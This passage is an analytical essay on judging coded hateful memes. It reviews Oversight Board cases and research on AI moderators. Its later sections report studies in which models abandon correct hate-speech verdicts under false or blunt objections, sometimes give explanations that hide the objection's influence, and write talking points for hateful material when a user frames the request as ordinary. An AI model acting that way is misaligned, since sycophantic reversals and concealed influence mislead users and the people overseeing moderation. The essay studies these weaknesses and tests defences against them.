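Even if authors always knew their intentions, their accounts would settle the matter only if they were also honest, and someone facing suspension or prosecution has an obvious reason to lie. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that people may suspect a lie about private intentions but can never refute it. If she is right, a moderator could only accept the author's explanation or reject it on a hunch.

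Camp replies that people can judge intentions from public evidence, as juries do. In 2016 Trump said he hoped Russia would find Hillary Clinton's missing emails. He later claimed that he had been joking in front of 25,000 people and that broadcasters had cut the laughter. But he had spoken at a small press conference where nobody laughed. This disproves the part of his explanation that others could check, though it doesn't prove what he was thinking.

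### How much an innocent gloss should change a moderator's mind

An innocent explanation is therefore evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often innocent posters would offer it than hateful ones would. Suppose a moderator is judging a meme that would count as satire if the poster was mocking Nazis and as hate if not. Before hearing from the poster, the moderator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the meme is hateful. The poster then says it was a joke.

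Both innocent and hateful posters would probably give this explanation. Suppose 90 percent of innocent posters and 80 percent of hateful ones would do so. As in the earlier example about dog whistles, the moderator can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the poster is hateful by the hateful share divided by the innocent share. The odds start at 60:40, or 1.5, and multiplying by 80/90 gives about 1.33. The explanation therefore lowers the probability that the poster is hateful only slightly, from 60 percent to 57 percent.

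Suppose the moderator finds a fact that holds for 30 percent of innocent posters but only 3 percent of hateful ones. For example, the account might have explained the same code and criticised its users weeks before anyone complained. The odds that the poster is hateful fall to 1.5 × 3/30 = 0.15, a probability of 13 percent. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such posts.

| What the moderator learns | Hateful posts | Innocent posts | Chance of hate |
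|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| The poster says it was a joke | 480 | 360 | 57% |
| The poster does not say so | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| The checkable fact holds | 18 | 120 | 13% |
| The checkable fact does not hold | 582 | 280 | 68% |

These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. A long, eloquent explanation is no better than a short one if hateful posters can write it just as easily. This also matters for AI models that read such explanations. The date of the earlier criticism matters for the same reason, since a poster can't go back and write it after the dispute has begun.

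The last row shows the risk of demanding proof. Most innocent posters in this example have no earlier post to point to, so the lack of one raises the chance of hate only from 60 to 68 percent. A moderator who treated every unsupported explanation as a lie would misjudge 280 of the 862 posters in that row.

### Removing a post without accusing its author

The strongest reason to accept innocent explanations is that many of them are true. Young people and people reading in a foreign language may be especially likely to miss a code. A platform that disbelieves them punishes them for not knowing something that most people don't know either.

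However, a platform can remove a post without deciding that its author is a bigot. Camp notes that people can fairly criticise someone who uses a slur without knowing it is offensive, though they regard deliberate harm as worse. *Communication and deniability* (2023), a psychology paper, also separates responsibility for a message's effects from judgements about the speaker's intention. It concludes that existing experiments, including its own, do not adequately control for those judgements. The experiments are therefore limited evidence about which denials people should believe.

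The law sometimes makes the same separation. In 1997 a Florida appeals court disqualified a trial judge from a case over a remark he said was a joke. The court accepted that he might have been joking, but based its ruling on the remark's reasonable effect on the party who had asked for his removal. It did not have to find that he was biased. Criminal punishment usually requires more than such an effect. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the state cannot convict someone of making a threat unless the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take it.

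A platform could follow this approach by removing the meme and explaining the code without penalizing the account. If the same person posted the code again, they could no longer say they had never heard of it. The approach would also keep the discussion on the post. Saul argues that debates about what is in a speaker's heart distract from what the speaker has said and done, and that people who want to believe in the speaker's innocence will always find a way to.

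The poster still loses a picture or a joke, and a notice that cites a rule against hateful conduct can feel like an accusation however politely the platform words it. Removal without blame is therefore reasonable only when the coded meaning is clear in context. If someone born in 1988 has put 88 in a username, and nothing else suggests a Nazi reference, the platform has no reason to remove it.

A platform also cannot always ignore the poster's intention. If someone says they shared a meme to condemn it, the moderator has to look for evidence of that in the caption, the replies and the rest of the account.

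## Six disputed posts and the context that decided them

Context is the information around a picture that helps a moderator work out what it means. Some of it comes with the post, but the rest takes time to find or requires knowledge the moderator may not have.

| Context | What it can reveal | How a moderator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | Whether the poster names a target, endorses the picture or criticises it | It comes with the post |
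| Thread | What the poster was responding to | The platform stores it, but someone has to open it |
| Account's history | Whether the poster has used or criticised the code before | The platform stores it, but it takes time to read |
| Local politics | Which people or events the picture refers to | From the moderator's own knowledge or from specialists |
| Audience's replies | How viewers understood the post | Only after people have seen it |
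| Date | Which events and which rules applied | The platform records it |

A platform's procedures can also stop moderators from using context they have. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision of 17 June 2022, Meta told its ordinary reviewers to apply the letter of its policy and not to evaluate intent. They could escalate a post to a specialised team that was allowed to consider intent and was better equipped to assess context.

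### The rats of Knin

In December 2021, a Facebook page that described itself as a news portal for Croatia posted an altered version of Disney's cartoon *The Pied Piper*, set in the Croatian city of Knin instead of Hamelin. In the new voice-over, rats who want a "pure rat country" harass the townspeople until a piper from the village of Čavoglave lures them into a tractor. The rats disappear forever and everyone lives happily ever after.

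The cartoon compares Serbs to vermin and celebrates their expulsion, but someone who knows nothing about Croatia would miss the references and see only an odd fairy tale about rats. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of 1991 to 1995. Croatian forces retook the city in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band became known for an anti-Serb war song. The rats' favourite song honours a Serbian leader from the Second World War.

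The video had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. Reviewers decided about 40 times, mostly on appeal, that it broke no rule, and none of them escalated it. After a certain number of these decisions, Meta's software rejected further reports without sending them to a person, which saved reviewers from judging the same video again.

All the reviewers spoke Croatian, so language wasn't the problem. They probably recognised the references, since many viewers evidently did. One commenter asked whether the page had considered the harm to Croats living in Serbia, which makes sense only if the rats represent Serbs. The Board inferred that the reviewers thought the policy required an explicit comparison. Meta's explanation supports this, because the company said it had assumed the policy's wording did not cover groups identified only by implication.

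Meta changed its position twice after the Board took the case. It first removed the video for violating the "spirit" of the hate speech policy, then decided that the video had violated the letter of the policy all along. The Board agreed, and recommended that Meta tell reviewers that implicit references count when people would reasonably understand them.

The Board and Meta still disagreed about whether the cartoon was also a veiled threat. Meta argued that calling for expulsion without violence is not a violent threat, and that the video would need a more overt connection to the violence of 1995. The Board replied that forced expulsion is itself violent and that the tractor made the connection. The page offered no innocent explanation, and an administrator told the Board only that they were involved with the page as a business associate.

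### A Turkish flag and two buttons

The Knin reviewers missed an implied attack, but in an earlier case moderators removed a joke because it contained an explicit one. On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of the "Two Buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon character struggles to choose between two buttons. A Turkish flag covered the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

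The meme could be mocking the Turkish government, which denies that the Ottoman Empire's mass killing of Armenians from 1915 was genocide. On that reading, the joke is that the Armenians can't have deserved something that never happened. Or the poster could have agreed with the statements and used a familiar cartoon to spread them.

One moderator found that the meme broke the hate speech policy, and another found that it broke a policy on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook (now Meta) removed the meme under the cruelty policy. After the user appealed, the company decided that it should have cited the hate speech policy instead, but it did not tell the user. Facebook argued that the poster's intent was unclear because the sweating character could be either condemning or embracing the statements.

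In *"Two buttons" meme* (May 2021), a majority of the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the post under the exception for hateful speech that people repeat to condemn it. People commonly use the template to expose a contradiction, and the Turkish flag attributed both statements to Turkey. The poster had also added a "thinking face" emoji, which is often sarcastic. The majority's reading is persuasive because somebody who sincerely denied the Armenian genocide would have little reason to show Turkey sweating over which excuse to use.

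The thread was less useful because the user had posted the meme in reply to a picture that had nothing to do with Armenia. The picture showed someone in a niqab, with a caption about prisoners, and appeared on a page that discusses religion from a secular point of view.

The poster's explanation was not much help either. The user told the Board that the meme pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event" and that humor is subjective, but did not make clear whom it mocked. A minority of the Board counted this against the user, arguing that satire may be ambiguous but must make clear whether it targets the Turkish government or the Armenians. The majority relied on the meme itself and argued that satire loses some of its effect if people must state their intent. In a later decision on reclaimed slurs, the Board confirmed that users need not state their intent if the context makes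 it clear.

The majority thought the meme might also fall under a narrow satire exception that Facebook had left out of its published rules. In its public account of the case, Meta (2023) wrote that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire." The Board recommended that the company publish the exception and let users invoke it when they appeal.

According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, users have been able to add an explanation to an appeal since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. In February 2024 they submitted more than 7.3 million appeals. Reviewers can give few of those appeals the attention the Board gave this one.

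### Squidward and the Holocaust

The satire exception came up again in the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024). On 8 September 2020 an Instagram user posted a picture of Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The text disputed the number of Jewish victims and claimed the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. The post denied the Holocaust openly rather than in code, so the only uncertainty was whether the poster meant it or was mocking people who do.

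Users reported the post six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, and either judged the post harmless or closed the report under rules that Meta had introduced to reduce reviewers' workload during the COVID-19 pandemic. Human reviewers handled the other two and cleared the post both times. In May 2023, more than three years after the pandemic began, software used the same rules to close an appeal from someone who had reported the post.

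The first human review of the post took place on 7 October 2020, five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Meta told the Board that before the ban, it would have removed such a post only if it also broke another rule. It said that only the second review, in May 2023, was a mistake. The Board thought that an older rule against mocking the victims of hate crimes already covered the post. Meta does not require its ordinary reviewers to record why they clear a post, so nobody could establish what went wrong in 2023.

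Meta removed the post after the Board selected the case. The poster then told the Board that they were an "LGBT comedian" parodying the beliefs of the alt-right, an American far-right movement. If true, this could have excused the post under the satire exception. The Board rejected the explanation because the meme repeated deniers' usual claims without exaggerating them, and the hashtags gave no sign of satire. The poster had also told users who criticised the post that its claims were "real history".

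That reply is the strongest evidence against the poster, who wrote it before needing an excuse for Meta or the Board. A comedian could have been staying in character, but neither the post nor the reply gave readers any sign of parody.

The Board also noted that Holocaust deniers often use this style of cartoon meme. This is weaker evidence, since Israel National News describes "Fun Facts" with Squidward as a popular template, and a real parody of deniers would look much the same. The Two Buttons template was more informative because it sets two statements against each other, while the Squidward template only displays the poster's text in a speech bubble.

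In the Two Buttons and Squidward cases, the Board gave more weight to the post and what the user had done with it than to how well the user explained the joke. The Two Buttons user won despite a poor explanation, and the Squidward user lost despite a good one.

The main disagreement was over the ban on Holocaust denial itself. A minority of the Board argued that UN human rights standards do not permit general bans on false claims about history, and that Meta had not shown that removal was the least intrusive way to prevent harm. The Future of Free Speech Project argued in a public comment that platforms should remove Holocaust denial only when it directly incites violence. The majority replied that denial is an attack on Jews and that warning labels would not protect them enough. The ADL thought the post should have been "an easy call".

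Meta removed the post but did not penalise the account, because the post was more than 90 days old. The Board added that a platform should not punish people for posts that its rules allowed when they wrote them.

### The same rune in two posts

In November 2024 Meta asked the Oversight Board to consider three Instagram posts with symbols that extremists use but that also have other meanings. Two contained the Odal rune, a letter from an old European alphabet. The Nazis appropriated the rune, and white supremacists still use it. The Board announced its decision, *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, on 12 June 2025.

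One post showed a woman wearing a T-shirt with an assault rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe", and a necklace with a swastika on an iron cross, a German military medal. The caption combined the rune with hearts and a rifle made of typed symbols. The other post showed drawings of a sword with the rune twined around it, along with a line on blood and fate from Ernst Jünger, a nationalist German writer who criticised the Nazi party. Its caption gave some of the rune's early history and offered prints for sale.

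Meta removed the "Defend Europe" post and left the drawings up, and the Board agreed with both decisions. The posts share an element but differ in what surrounds it, like a hateful meme and its benign confounder. The Board found that the signs in the "Defend Europe" post did not necessarily break the rules individually, but together they explicitly glorified white supremacy. It considered the sword in the drawings a possible sign of violence, but not enough by itself to justify removing them.

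A moderator who counts signs this way should check whether they are independent. The Board listed both the T-shirt's slogan and its Fraktur typeface, an old German style of lettering associated with Nazis, but anyone who bought the shirt for the slogan got the typeface with it. The swastika is much stronger evidence than either.

The ruling on the drawings also doesn't establish what the artist believed. The caption called the rune a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family" and didn't mention that the Nazis used it. Either an artist interested in runes or one who admires the Nazis could have written that caption. None of the three users sent the Board a statement.

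The remaining post, from April 2016, divided the Board. It showed a woman with her face half covered, along with the words "Slavic Army" and a kolovrat, a type of swastika. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) notes that some pagans use the symbol without apparent extremist intent. The caption expressed pride in being Slavic and hope that the user's people would "wake up". The post had fewer than 100 views and stayed up for more than eight years, until Meta chose it for referral and removed it.

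A majority of the Board thought the post glorified white nationalism. A minority objected that Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings, and that the post posed no risk of imminent harm. The minority suggested that Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of removing it. Meta removed the post because it considered the kolovrat a reference to a hateful ideology, and its policy prohibits such references even without glorification.

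Meta treats the two symbols differently. It classes the kolovrat among symbols that mostly appear in connection with dangerous groups, so ordinary reviewers remove it unless the post is, for example, a political discussion. The Odal rune is on a very short list of symbols with common innocent uses, and specialised teams judge it in context. If either symbol appears with no caption or other context, Meta removes the post as an "unclear reference" but does not penalise the account. Meta can therefore remove a picture of a kolovrat that a pagan posts without comment.

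The Board worried that such rules remove too many innocent posts, and that Meta's data were not detailed enough to show whether they do. In the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza favored the opposite default, presuming "a good and reasonable use" when a word has several uses, but acknowledged that this involves trade-offs. When there is too little context to decide, Meta will misjudge some posters under either default.

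### What a model would miss

The table compares the facts that decided each case with the information a model would lack if it saw only the caption and the image, including any text in the image.

| Post | Facts that decided the case | What the model would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Knin cartoon | Place names, song and tractor, with viewers' comments as confirmation | The comments, and the narration and song if it received no sound |
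| Two Buttons | Template, flag, emoji and Turkey's position on the genocide | Nothing in the post, but it would need to know the template and the history |
| Squidward | The false claims and the "real history" reply | The reply |
| "Defend Europe" and the rune drawings | The combination of symbols, slogans and captions | Nothing, if it received every picture in the post |
| Kolovrat | The symbol, "Slavic Army" and the caption | Nothing in the post, though the Board still disagreed |

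No model can tell from the Squidward picture that its author later called the claims "real history". A model may have learned in training about Operation Storm and Turkey's denial of the genocide, but it still has to apply that knowledge without a hint, which GPT-3 rarely did when asked about dog whistles.

The account's history played a limited role in the Knin case. The Board identified the rats as Serbs from the video and the responses to it. Experts also told the Board that the page was known for anti-Serb sentiments, and the Board considered this when it weighed the harm of leaving the video up. An account's history would matter more if the poster claimed not to know a code, as the Brandenburg politician did.

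Four decisions can't show how often each kind of context matters, because the Board selects cases that raise wider questions and Meta chose the posts with symbols. The Board also has far more help than an ordinary reviewer. For the Knin case, it commissioned independent research and had help from linguists and an advisory firm.

Still, the Knin case suggests that more context would not be enough. The reviewers had the whole video and spoke the language, but they apparently followed a rule requiring them to disregard what the video implied. A model with the same instructions might well have cleared it too.

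Meta is now giving much of this work to AI. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, warned in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced an inquiry into language models as moderators.

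Meta employees have made similar complaints. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they told The Guardian the AI systems often miss nuance and remove posts they shouldn't. Meta responded that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because coded memes are probably too small a share of what Meta reviews to affect the average much.

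Human reviewers also miss coded abuse. In a later case, the Oversight Board considered two posts that used monkey emojis to abuse Black people. Automated systems and then human reviewers had left both up, although 62 people had reported one of them. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that combats online antisemitism, reports that in its February decision the Board called on Meta to strengthen both automated and human moderation against such codes.

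Giving a model the thread and replies would supply some of the context it lacks, but replies can also mislead. The comments on the Knin video were good evidence because people were reacting to it rather than trying to persuade a moderator. A poster who expects a moderator to read the thread has a reason to put an innocent explanation there.

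## Whether models accept innocent explanations too readily

A false innocent explanation in a thread or an appeal can mislead an AI moderator only if the model gives it too much weight. Language models are prone to this because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A common account is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) notes that public reports of sycophancy led OpenAI to return ChatGPT to an earlier version.

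A model is sycophantic if it drops a correct verdict just because somebody disagreed with it, but some objections are good reasons to change a verdict. If a platform removes the montage of Hitler and Putin and the poster points out that it condemns them both, the model should reverse its verdict, because the picture supports the objection. To measure sycophancy, researchers need questions with known answers and objections that they know to be false.

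### Changed answers in mathematics and medicine

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The objections escalated from a plain contradiction to a claim of expertise, then a supporting argument, and finally an invented citation. In 58.2 percent of cases, the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Models that changed an answer tended to keep the new one as the objections continued.

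Most of the changes behind the 58.2 percent figure were improvements. A wrong answer became right in 43.5 percent of cases, and a right answer became wrong in 14.7 percent. Fanous and colleagues reported the two separately but counted both as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a later test, criticises this for giving the same label to a model that yields to pressure and a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge, which is the purpose of an appeal to a moderator.

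The 14.7 percent may also understate the problem, because only answers that were right to begin with can become wrong, and the rate among those answers would be higher.

*FIGS* adds that *SycEval* misses sycophancy that leaves the answer unchanged, such as unwarranted praise for the user. An assistant might correctly tell a user that a meme is antisemitic, then add that the user obviously shared it in fun. A test that checked only the verdict would count this response as a success.

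### The same argument as a reply and as one of two options

Kim and Khashabi tested whether models judge an argument differently when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The tested model was right in about half the pairs. In one version, they presented the conflicting answer and its reasoning as a user's reply, and in the other they showed the model both answers at once and asked it to choose the better one.

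On average, the models abandoned a right answer 45 percent of the time when the argument came as a reply and 31 percent of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1's rates were 24 and 13 percent. GPT-4o mini was the only model that abandoned right answers more often in the side-by-side comparison.

The models took some account of argument quality. Another AI model scored the arguments in 319 of the disputes, and those that changed a model's answer scored higher on average than those that didn't. But a simulated user who wrote only "The answer should be C" was more persuasive than one who gave a full argument. Models abandoned 76 percent of their right answers after this remark, compared with 16 percent after a formal message that also contained only the other answer.

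Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to the casual, assertive style of the remark. However, only the formal message included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account, and that may explain part of the difference. If so, that helps platforms, because they control the model's instructions but not how posters write.

The researchers scored each approach by subtracting the share of right answers that models abandoned from the share of wrong answers that they corrected. The side-by-side comparison scored highest, at 25 percentage points, while the blunt remark scored 17. Kim and Khashabi therefore advise people who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the dispute as a comparison. A platform could handle appeals the same way, by giving the original reasons and the poster's explanation to a model that has not yet judged the meme. In the ARCADE debate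 described earlier, the judge similarly reads arguments for both sides.

Some deference to a poster who explains a meme is reasonable, because the poster may know something that the model does not. Multiple-choice questions are different because they have one right answer, which doesn't depend on what a person meant.

### False objections to correct verdicts on hate

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, ran a similar test on hate speech. A model first judged whether a text was hateful. It then received a false objection, supposedly from a trained human reviewer, and judged the text again. Whitewashing is arguing the model out of a correct "hateful" verdict, and smearing is arguing it out of a correct "harmless" one.

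The whitewashing objections resemble the innocent explanations described earlier, presenting a hateful text as humor, for example, or as talk among members of a group. The smearing objections present an ordinary text as prejudiced or as a coded attack. Some objections contain only disagreement with the model, while others add a reason, a different rule for what counts as hate, or both. GPT-5.1 drafted the reasons, and people checked that they were relevant and seemed plausible.

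The texts came from two English collections. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social media posts that involve stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus emphasises hate that depends on context. The table shows the percentage of Implicit Hate Corpus texts that each model judged correctly before and after an objection that combined a reason with a rule.

| Model | Hateful, before | Hateful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
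|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.7 | 60.5 | 76.8 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.0 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 71.9 | 20.4 | 77.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6 | 57.0 | 35.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 72.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2 | 0.7 | 45.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-5.1 performed best overall after the false objections, but it missed 40 percent of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 55 percent of the harmless ones. Claude 4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-5.1 before the objections but far less accurate after them. A model's accuracy before objections is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle an appeal.

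Larger models did not withstand the objections better. Lu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, on the Social Bias texts. After the objections, the largest model's score fell from 79 to 20 percent and the smallest's from 65 to 43 percent. The smallest did better only because it labelled nearly everything hateful, so it kept most of its correct verdicts on hateful texts but lost almost all of those on harmless ones.

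### Most models moved more easily towards "hateful"

Smearing reduced most models' accuracy more than whitewashing, the tactic of offering innocent explanations. On the Implicit Hate texts, the combined objection lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B by an average of 23 percent on hateful texts and 70 percent on harmless ones. Gemma4-E4B barely changed its verdicts on hateful texts, but after smearing it got only 15 percent of the harmless ones right.

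The imbalance can't be due only to the smearing arguments being better than the whitewashing ones, because it also appeared when the supposed reviewer gave no argument. When the reviewer merely disagreed, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 2 points on hateful texts and by 14 on harmless ones.

Safety training may have taught these models to risk flagging a harmless text rather than miss hate, but Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

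Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, abandoned its correct verdicts more often on hateful texts than on harmless ones. The difference is clearer on the Social Bias texts, where disagreement alone cut its accuracy from 75 to 13 percent on hateful texts and from 71 to 36 percent on harmless ones. A platform that used this model to decide appeals would restore most hateful posts whose removal a supposed reviewer disputed.

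Lu and colleagues describe these leanings as stable for most models, but GPT-5.1's was not. On the Social Bias texts, the combined objection lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 56 percent on hateful texts and from 90 to 71 percent on harmless ones, so it was slightly easier to push towards "harmless". To learn which way a model leans, a platform would have to test it on content like the platform's own.

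### Verdicts that survive with less confidence

A model can keep its verdict and still become less sure of it. Lu and colleagues measured this with the probability *P* that a model gives to the correct label:

ΔP = P after the objection − P before it

Across Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, whitewashing reversed 20.5 percent of the correct verdicts on the Social Bias texts and made another 5.2 percent drift, meaning that the verdict stayed correct but *P* changed by more than 0.15. Smearing reversed 57.0 percent and made another 4.8 percent drift.

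Few verdicts drift, but those that do matter to a platform that acts on scores. For example, such a platform might delete a post automatically only if it scores 0.95 or above. If an objection lowers a hateful post's score from 0.97 to 0.80, the model still labels the post hateful, but the platform no longer deletes it automatically.

The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B to explain its final verdicts. After the combined objection on the Social Bias texts, the model acknowledged in 60.5 percent of the explanations that the reviewer had changed its judgement, and defended its original verdict in 29 percent. In the rest, it reinterpreted the text to fit the reviewer's label without mentioning any change. With another kind of objection, this happened in about a third of cases on the Implicit Hate texts. Someone who read only such an explanation would think the model had reached the reviewer's label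 independently.

These explanations came from a separate request after the verdict, so they may not describe how the model reached it. They are useful mainly as a warning that an appeals system could hide the influence of the objection if it stores only the final explanation.

### Objections that are right

A model that never changed its answer would pass this test perfectly but be useless for appeals, so Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B reviewers who argued for the correct label. Accuracy improved in every case. On the Social Bias texts, Qwen3-8B scored 75.9 percent alone, 97.3 percent when the reviewers were always right and 22.3 percent when they were always wrong.

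Qwen3-8B was mostly copying the reviewer. If reviewers are right in a share *r* of cases, and their mistakes are no more common on difficult texts than on easy ones, the model's accuracy is

97.3r + 22.3(1 − r).

If the reviewers are right 90 percent of the time (r = 0.9), this gives an accuracy of 89.8 percent, almost the same as their own. The reviewers improve the model's accuracy only if they are right more than about 71 percent of the time.

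Trained reviewers might well exceed that. Unlike reviewers, posters who appeal almost always argue that their post is harmless. They are right only as often as the removed posts really are harmless, and a model that copied their answer would restore hateful and harmless posts alike. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, an explanation that people would offer for both hateful and harmless posts should hardly change the verdict.

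### Defences that moved the errors

Lu and colleagues tried three simple defences against the combined objection. The first added a second supposed reviewer who argued for the correct label, so the model received both sides. The other two were instructions given after the model had revised its verdict. One told the model to check the verdict again, and the other told it to disregard the reviewer and judge the text afresh. The table shows the percentage of texts that Qwen3-8B judged correctly.

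| Condition | Implicit Hate, hateful | Implicit Hate, harmless | Social Bias, hateful | Social Bias, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 93.6 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 66.6 |
| False objection, no defence | 57.0 | 2.0 | 38.1 | 6.4 |
| Second reviewer added | 99.9 | 3.1 | 99.8 | 7.6 |
| Told to check again | 55.9 | 12.1 | 35.4 | 21.1 |
| Told to judge afresh | 62.3 | 28.1 | 41.6 | 47.0 |

With the second reviewer, overall accuracy on the Implicit Hate texts rose from 30 to 52 percent. Half of the test texts were evidently hateful, so a program that labelled everything hateful would have scored 50 percent. With two reviewers in conflict, Qwen3-8B labelled almost everything hateful, which stopped the whitewashing but wrongly flagged nearly all of the harmless texts. Gemma4-E4B reacted in much the same way, and its accuracy on harmless texts fell a little further.

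A platform couldn't use this defence as tested, because the researchers had the second reviewer argue for the label they knew to be correct, and a real platform wouldn't know the correct label in advance.

The instruction to judge afresh restored many of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts on harmless texts but few of those on hateful ones. The model still missed more than half of the hateful Social Bias texts. Gemma4-E4B's overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points with either instruction.

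Asking a model to reconsider is not a safeguard against false objections. In a separate experiment, the researchers followed a false objection with a neutral request to reconsider, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further. The objection was still part of the conversation, which suggests that a platform should run the second review in a new session, as Kim and Khashabi recommend.

Training worked much better than instructions. Lu and colleagues trained three small open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of verdicts under this kind of pressure. Before training, the combined objection reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 60 percent on hateful texts and 93 percent on harmless ones. After training, the reductions were 0.6 and 4.3 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost nearly all its correct verdicts, now correctly classified 80 percent of the hateful texts and 73 percent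 of the harmless ones in Implicit Hate after the objection.

This result shows that training can reduce the weakness. But the published results for the trained models cover only false objections. A model could get the same scores by learning to ignore reviewers altogether, and then it would also reject true explanations. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the trained models on correct objections too. The training also raised the models' accuracy when nobody objected, so part of the improvement probably came from learning how the two collections define hate.

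### How far the results apply to posters and memes

The objections in this study came from a supposed reviewer, whom the model had some reason to trust as a trained colleague. A poster has an obvious interest in the outcome, so a sensible judge would trust a poster less. The study may therefore exaggerate how easily a poster could change a verdict.

A model might accept an innocent explanation more readily when it comes from the user. Developers train assistants to help their users, and Kim and Khashabi found that casual remarks from a user could be more persuasive than formal arguments. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same explanation several times and changing only its supposed source, from reviewer to poster to user.

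Lu and colleagues used only English text and leave memes to future work. A picture could make a model more robust if it contains evidence against the explanation, such as an SS uniform in a meme that is supposedly about a cartoon frog. It could also make the model less robust if the model can't tell what the picture means, as with many coded memes, because the model then has little evidence to weigh against a confident explanation. Similarly, among the text cases Lu and colleagues inspected, those in which only a reason changed the verdict were often short or ambiguous.

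Some labels are also open to argument. The Implicit Hate Corpus labels the text "hope everything goes well at berkeley today" as hateful, apparently because the writer was cheering on white supremacists. Nothing in the words shows that, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the label is hard to infer from the text. If a model gives way to a reviewer who calls such a sentence harmless, its mistake is understandable, because only the context could prove the reviewer wrong.

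The models also couldn't express doubt, because they had to answer "hateful" or "normal". On a real platform, a model could send a disputed post to a person. The study didn't test human moderators, who might also change many of their verdicts after a confident note from a colleague, so the results don't show that models are more easily swayed than people.

### Chatbots that receive hateful images and documents

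Users can mislead an assistant by asking for help with a task and treating the hateful content as unremarkable, without ever disputing the assistant's verdict. The ADL tested this in its AI Index, which covers six chatbots. According to the ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, and both people and AI models assessed the answers. The researchers tried to imitate average users rather than people with bad intentions.

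The chats covered three categories of content, which the ADL calls anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. They took five forms: survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. In the image and document tests, the researchers uploaded hateful material and asked for talking points in favor of its ideology, according to Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*, a repost of an article from The Verge.

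The index scores each chatbot from 0 to 100. Except in the survey questions, the highest scores went to answers that told the user the content was harmful and explained why. Swindle, in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, reports overall scores of 80 for Anthropic's Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Google's Gemini, 31 for Meta's Llama and 21 for xAI's Grok.

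On average, the chatbots did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Grok's results varied especially sharply by format. Gizmodo reports that it did very well on survey questions about anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist statements but scored zero on 5 of the 15 combinations of category and format. The ADL's report, which Digitpatrox quotes, describes "almost complete failure in image analysis" and poor performance in longer conversations. It concludes that Grok may not be useful for detecting memes.

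The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a chatbot that writes talking points for a hateful image may have either missed the hate or recognised it and done what the user asked. Grok's good survey results suggest that compliance was at least part of the problem. If so, the same model might do better when a platform asks it directly whether an image is hateful. This contrast supports the earlier warning that results can differ between moderation and assistant use.

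DeepSeek's answers also changed with how requests were framed. It refused to write talking points for Holocaust denial but wrote some about the supposedly underappreciated role of Jewish financial networks in American history. The second request framed an old conspiracy theory as neglected history, much as an innocent explanation makes a hateful meme seem ordinary.

Digitpatrox notes that other Jewish groups and some of the ADL's own staff dispute its definitions of antisemitism and its positions on anti-Zionism. The ADL's anti-Zionist category includes both the conspiracy theory that Zionists helped plan the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the claim that the United Nations had no right to create Israel, which is a position in a political and legal dispute. A chatbot that set out both sides of that dispute without calling the claim harmful would presumably lose points.

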